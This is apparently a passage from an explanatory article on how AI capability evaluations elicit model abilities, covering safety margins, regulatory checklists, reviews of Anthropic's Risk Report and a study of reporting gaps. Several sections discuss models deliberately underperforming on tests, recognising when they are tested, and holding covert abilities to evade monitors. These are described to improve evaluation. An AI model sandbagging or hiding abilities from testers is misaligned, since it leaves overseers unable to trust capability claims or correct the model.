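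Redwood Research thought the models of the time were incapable of such targeted sandbagging. A developer who could show this would probably only need to prompt a helpful-only model. That shortcut looks less safe now that newer models recognise so many tests. For a model that might act on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify assuming full elicitation. Testers would have no human attacker to compare themselves with, so they would have to get close to the model's true limit.

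### Safety margins

A safety margin allows for improvements that nobody has found yet. In 2024 METR proposed a way to estimate what a model could do with moderate further effort, without the testers doing all of that work. The testers would improve the agent on a set of development tasks, run it on separate test tasks, and sort the remaining failures by cause.

Some failures are spurious, which means a simple, general fix would remove them. For example, a scaffold might cut off the instructions, or a model might give up with most of its tokens unused. Testers could fix the fault and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Other failures, such as bad reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Testers had to try to reduce these on the development tasks, but any that remained in the test counted as failures. If a model passes 30 of 100 tasks and 12 of its failures are spurious,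 counting those 12 as successes raises its score from 30% to 42%.

The testers would then declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that any safety margin they had calculated was sufficient. METR suggested checking this later by asking another team to beat the score, and also suggested trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

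Choosing the size of the margin is hard. Past gains give a starting point, but the margin depends on whether those gains are measured in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose a new scaffold once raised an older model's score from 5% to 12.5%. If a similar discovery adds the same amount in log-odds to a model that scores 30%, that model will reach 54%, which is above the company's limit of 50%. Adding the older model's gain of 7.5 percentage points would instead give 37.5%, which is below the limit.

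The company also needs to specify how long a margin is meant to hold. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can retest as elicitation methods improve, so the margin has to last only until the next test. If it publishes the weights, it can't take them back, so the margin has to cover all later improvements in those methods.

Companies also use tests of one model to decide whether it is safe to train the next. This requires further assumptions, including that warning signs appear before the dangerous ability does, and that they appear early enough for testers to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can rigorously justify either assumption at present.

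### What evaluators and regulators ask for

AISI has turned its elicitation practice into a checklist. Its researchers set a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against leaks of test data. They record both failed and successful attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. The checklist also covers serious faults in the setup, the use of tools and the search for better prompts. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that are still developing.

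The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might realistically misuse a model, and to use methods that reduce the risk of sandbagging. They also agree to set safety margins that allow for under-elicitation and later gains in capability. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

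Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to go further and make developers publish every assumption behind a safety claim based on tests. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the experts found them inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart also say many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, so a strict version of this rule would probably halt much of today's frontier development.

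### Low risk because of limited capability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an inability argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Its first supporting claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the abilities a model would need to do harm unnoticed. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

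In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

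Their judgement relies heavily on the models not having underperformed on purpose. If misalignment can't be ruled out, neither can the possibility that a model did so on the tests that made its capabilities look limited. A team of 100 contractors does not solve this problem, because the possible adversary is the model itself.

Some evidence about capability comes from outside safety tests, so the reasoning isn't entirely circular. To hide its general programming skill, a model would have to underperform in everyday work while many engineers were training it to program better. Limits on broad, commercially useful skills are therefore fairly believable, but a claim that the model lacks a narrow skill, such as evading a particular monitor, needs direct evidence. Testers would have to fine-tune the model on closely related tasks and compare its results with and without signs that it is being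 tested.

An argument from limited capability also weakens as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded from tests of public models that AI R&D capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

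Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

### How much ability is still unused

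The right margin depends on how much capability current models have that nobody has yet elicited. AI safety researchers argued about this online when GPT-5 was new.

Those who believe in a large reserve point out that when OpenAI released GPT-3, most of what people later did with it was unknown. Companies put far more effort into building the next model than into studying old ones, so they may never find out what each old model could have done. On this view, people will know much better in three years how to use today's models, even if nobody can name the techniques now. A model might therefore be well past a company's danger threshold by the time a test shows it reaching that threshold.

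The opposing view is that reinforcement learning has already done most of the elicitation, at least on tasks that a program can check. Companies reward models for success on huge numbers of such tasks, which should bring out most of what helps with them. In METR's 2024 experiments, OpenAI's post-training improved GPT-4 far more than METR's scaffolds did, which fits this view. Its proponents also ask for examples of useful tasks that current models could do with better elicitation. One suggested asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match today's if elicited as well as possible.

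Some researchers accept that models are under-elicited on messy work with no clear marking scheme, such as running a shop. They propose assuming, as a rough limit, that with better elicitation a model could do messy tasks as well as checkable ones. A critic replied that this limit may be useful but is not enough for high-quality assurance, because it can't account for causes of underperformance that nobody has thought of.

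People disagree partly about which setups count. One sceptic of a large reserve of unelicited capability guessed that spending vast amounts on inference might bring performance forward by 6 to 12 months, but at an impractical cost. A safety tester worried about a wealthy attacker can't dismiss that possibility, because larger token budgets helped considerably on AISI's hacking tasks.

The evidence suggests that, with a fixed budget, models have little unused ability on familiar office and programming tasks. Yao and colleagues gained almost nothing on average by choosing a separate scaffold for each model. Models may have much more unused ability on unfamiliar tasks, as the effect of OpenAI's harness on ARC-AGI-3 suggests. The proposed comparison with older models would be informative, but requiring an old model to match a new one is too strict a test for safety purposes. An old model's unused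 ability matters if it takes the model past a threshold that its testers said it would stay below.

### What published papers disclose

Readers can't judge how hard a tester tried unless the tester says what they did. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how often researchers report this. They used a language model to sort 112,303 records of papers, mostly from January 2022 to April 2026, and included 18,574 papers that tested language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and education. They obtained machine-readable full text for 4,766 of them.

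| Detail | Share of full-text papers that give it, where it applies |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Use of tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

The figure for reasoning mode comes from 111 of 524 papers on models that have such a mode. Only 2.2% of abstracts on these models mention it. Reporting is improving slowly. The share of papers that give every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

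The omissions matter more because so many papers generalise. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI as a whole instead of the model tested. That model was often well behind the best available, with a median gap of 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This estimate generally assumes that testing took place 180 days before publication if a paper gave no test date. Among the 746 usable papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, so the size of the lag is uncertain.

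The audit doesn't show that better elicitation would have changed any paper's result. To illustrate how much settings might matter, Gringras and Salahshoor start with a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and reduce it to 9.9% through nine downgrades. Only three of the downgrades come from measured comparisons on that benchmark, and each of those three also switches to an older model, so the illustration mixes elicitation with capability.

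Their proposed remedy is a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI:

| Part | What the paper should state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version; provider and means of access; dates of the test |
| Comparison | Which tier of the model family, and why; whether the claim concerns the frontier, deployed models or that tier; what the model is compared with |
| Setup | Reasoning mode; reasoning effort; tools and retrieval; scaffold; prompting strategy |
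| Results | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits the model's exact version or reasoning mode, or if its claim doesn't suit the tier of model it tested. They estimate that meeting this minimum takes about two sentences. The checklist's separate specification sets a different minimum, the version and the test date, and they have not yet reconciled the two.

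The experiments in a paper that followed the checklist would be much easier to repeat. But the checklist has no item for setups the researchers tried and abandoned, so readers can't use it to judge how large the elicitation gap might be.

### A minimal report for a capability claim

For a claim that a model *can* do something, the checklist is nearly enough, provided that the tester also confirms that the scorer marked the work correctly. A claim that a model *can't* do something should also include:

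- the tasks and the class of users that the claim covers
- every setup the testers tried, with its score and the effort they put into it
- the score at several budgets, and whether runs ended because the budget ran out or because the agent stopped
- any fine-tuning, and how well the same method worked on a model with a known hidden ability
- the reasons for thinking that the model wasn't holding back
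- the safety margin, the basis for it and the date when it expires

The company in the hacking example might report that the best of 40 setups scored 30% on new tasks in November, with a standard error of 3 points and a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. Scores were still rising by 2 points with each doubling of the budget. Fine-tuning on related tasks added nothing, although the same training recovered 90% of an ability that the testers had hidden in a copy of the model. The model scored the same whether or not the tasks showed signs of being a test. The company expects no individual or small criminal group to score above 45% before it retests the model in February. This claim is much narrower than "the model can't hack", but an outsider working alone could disprove it by scoring 46% in December.
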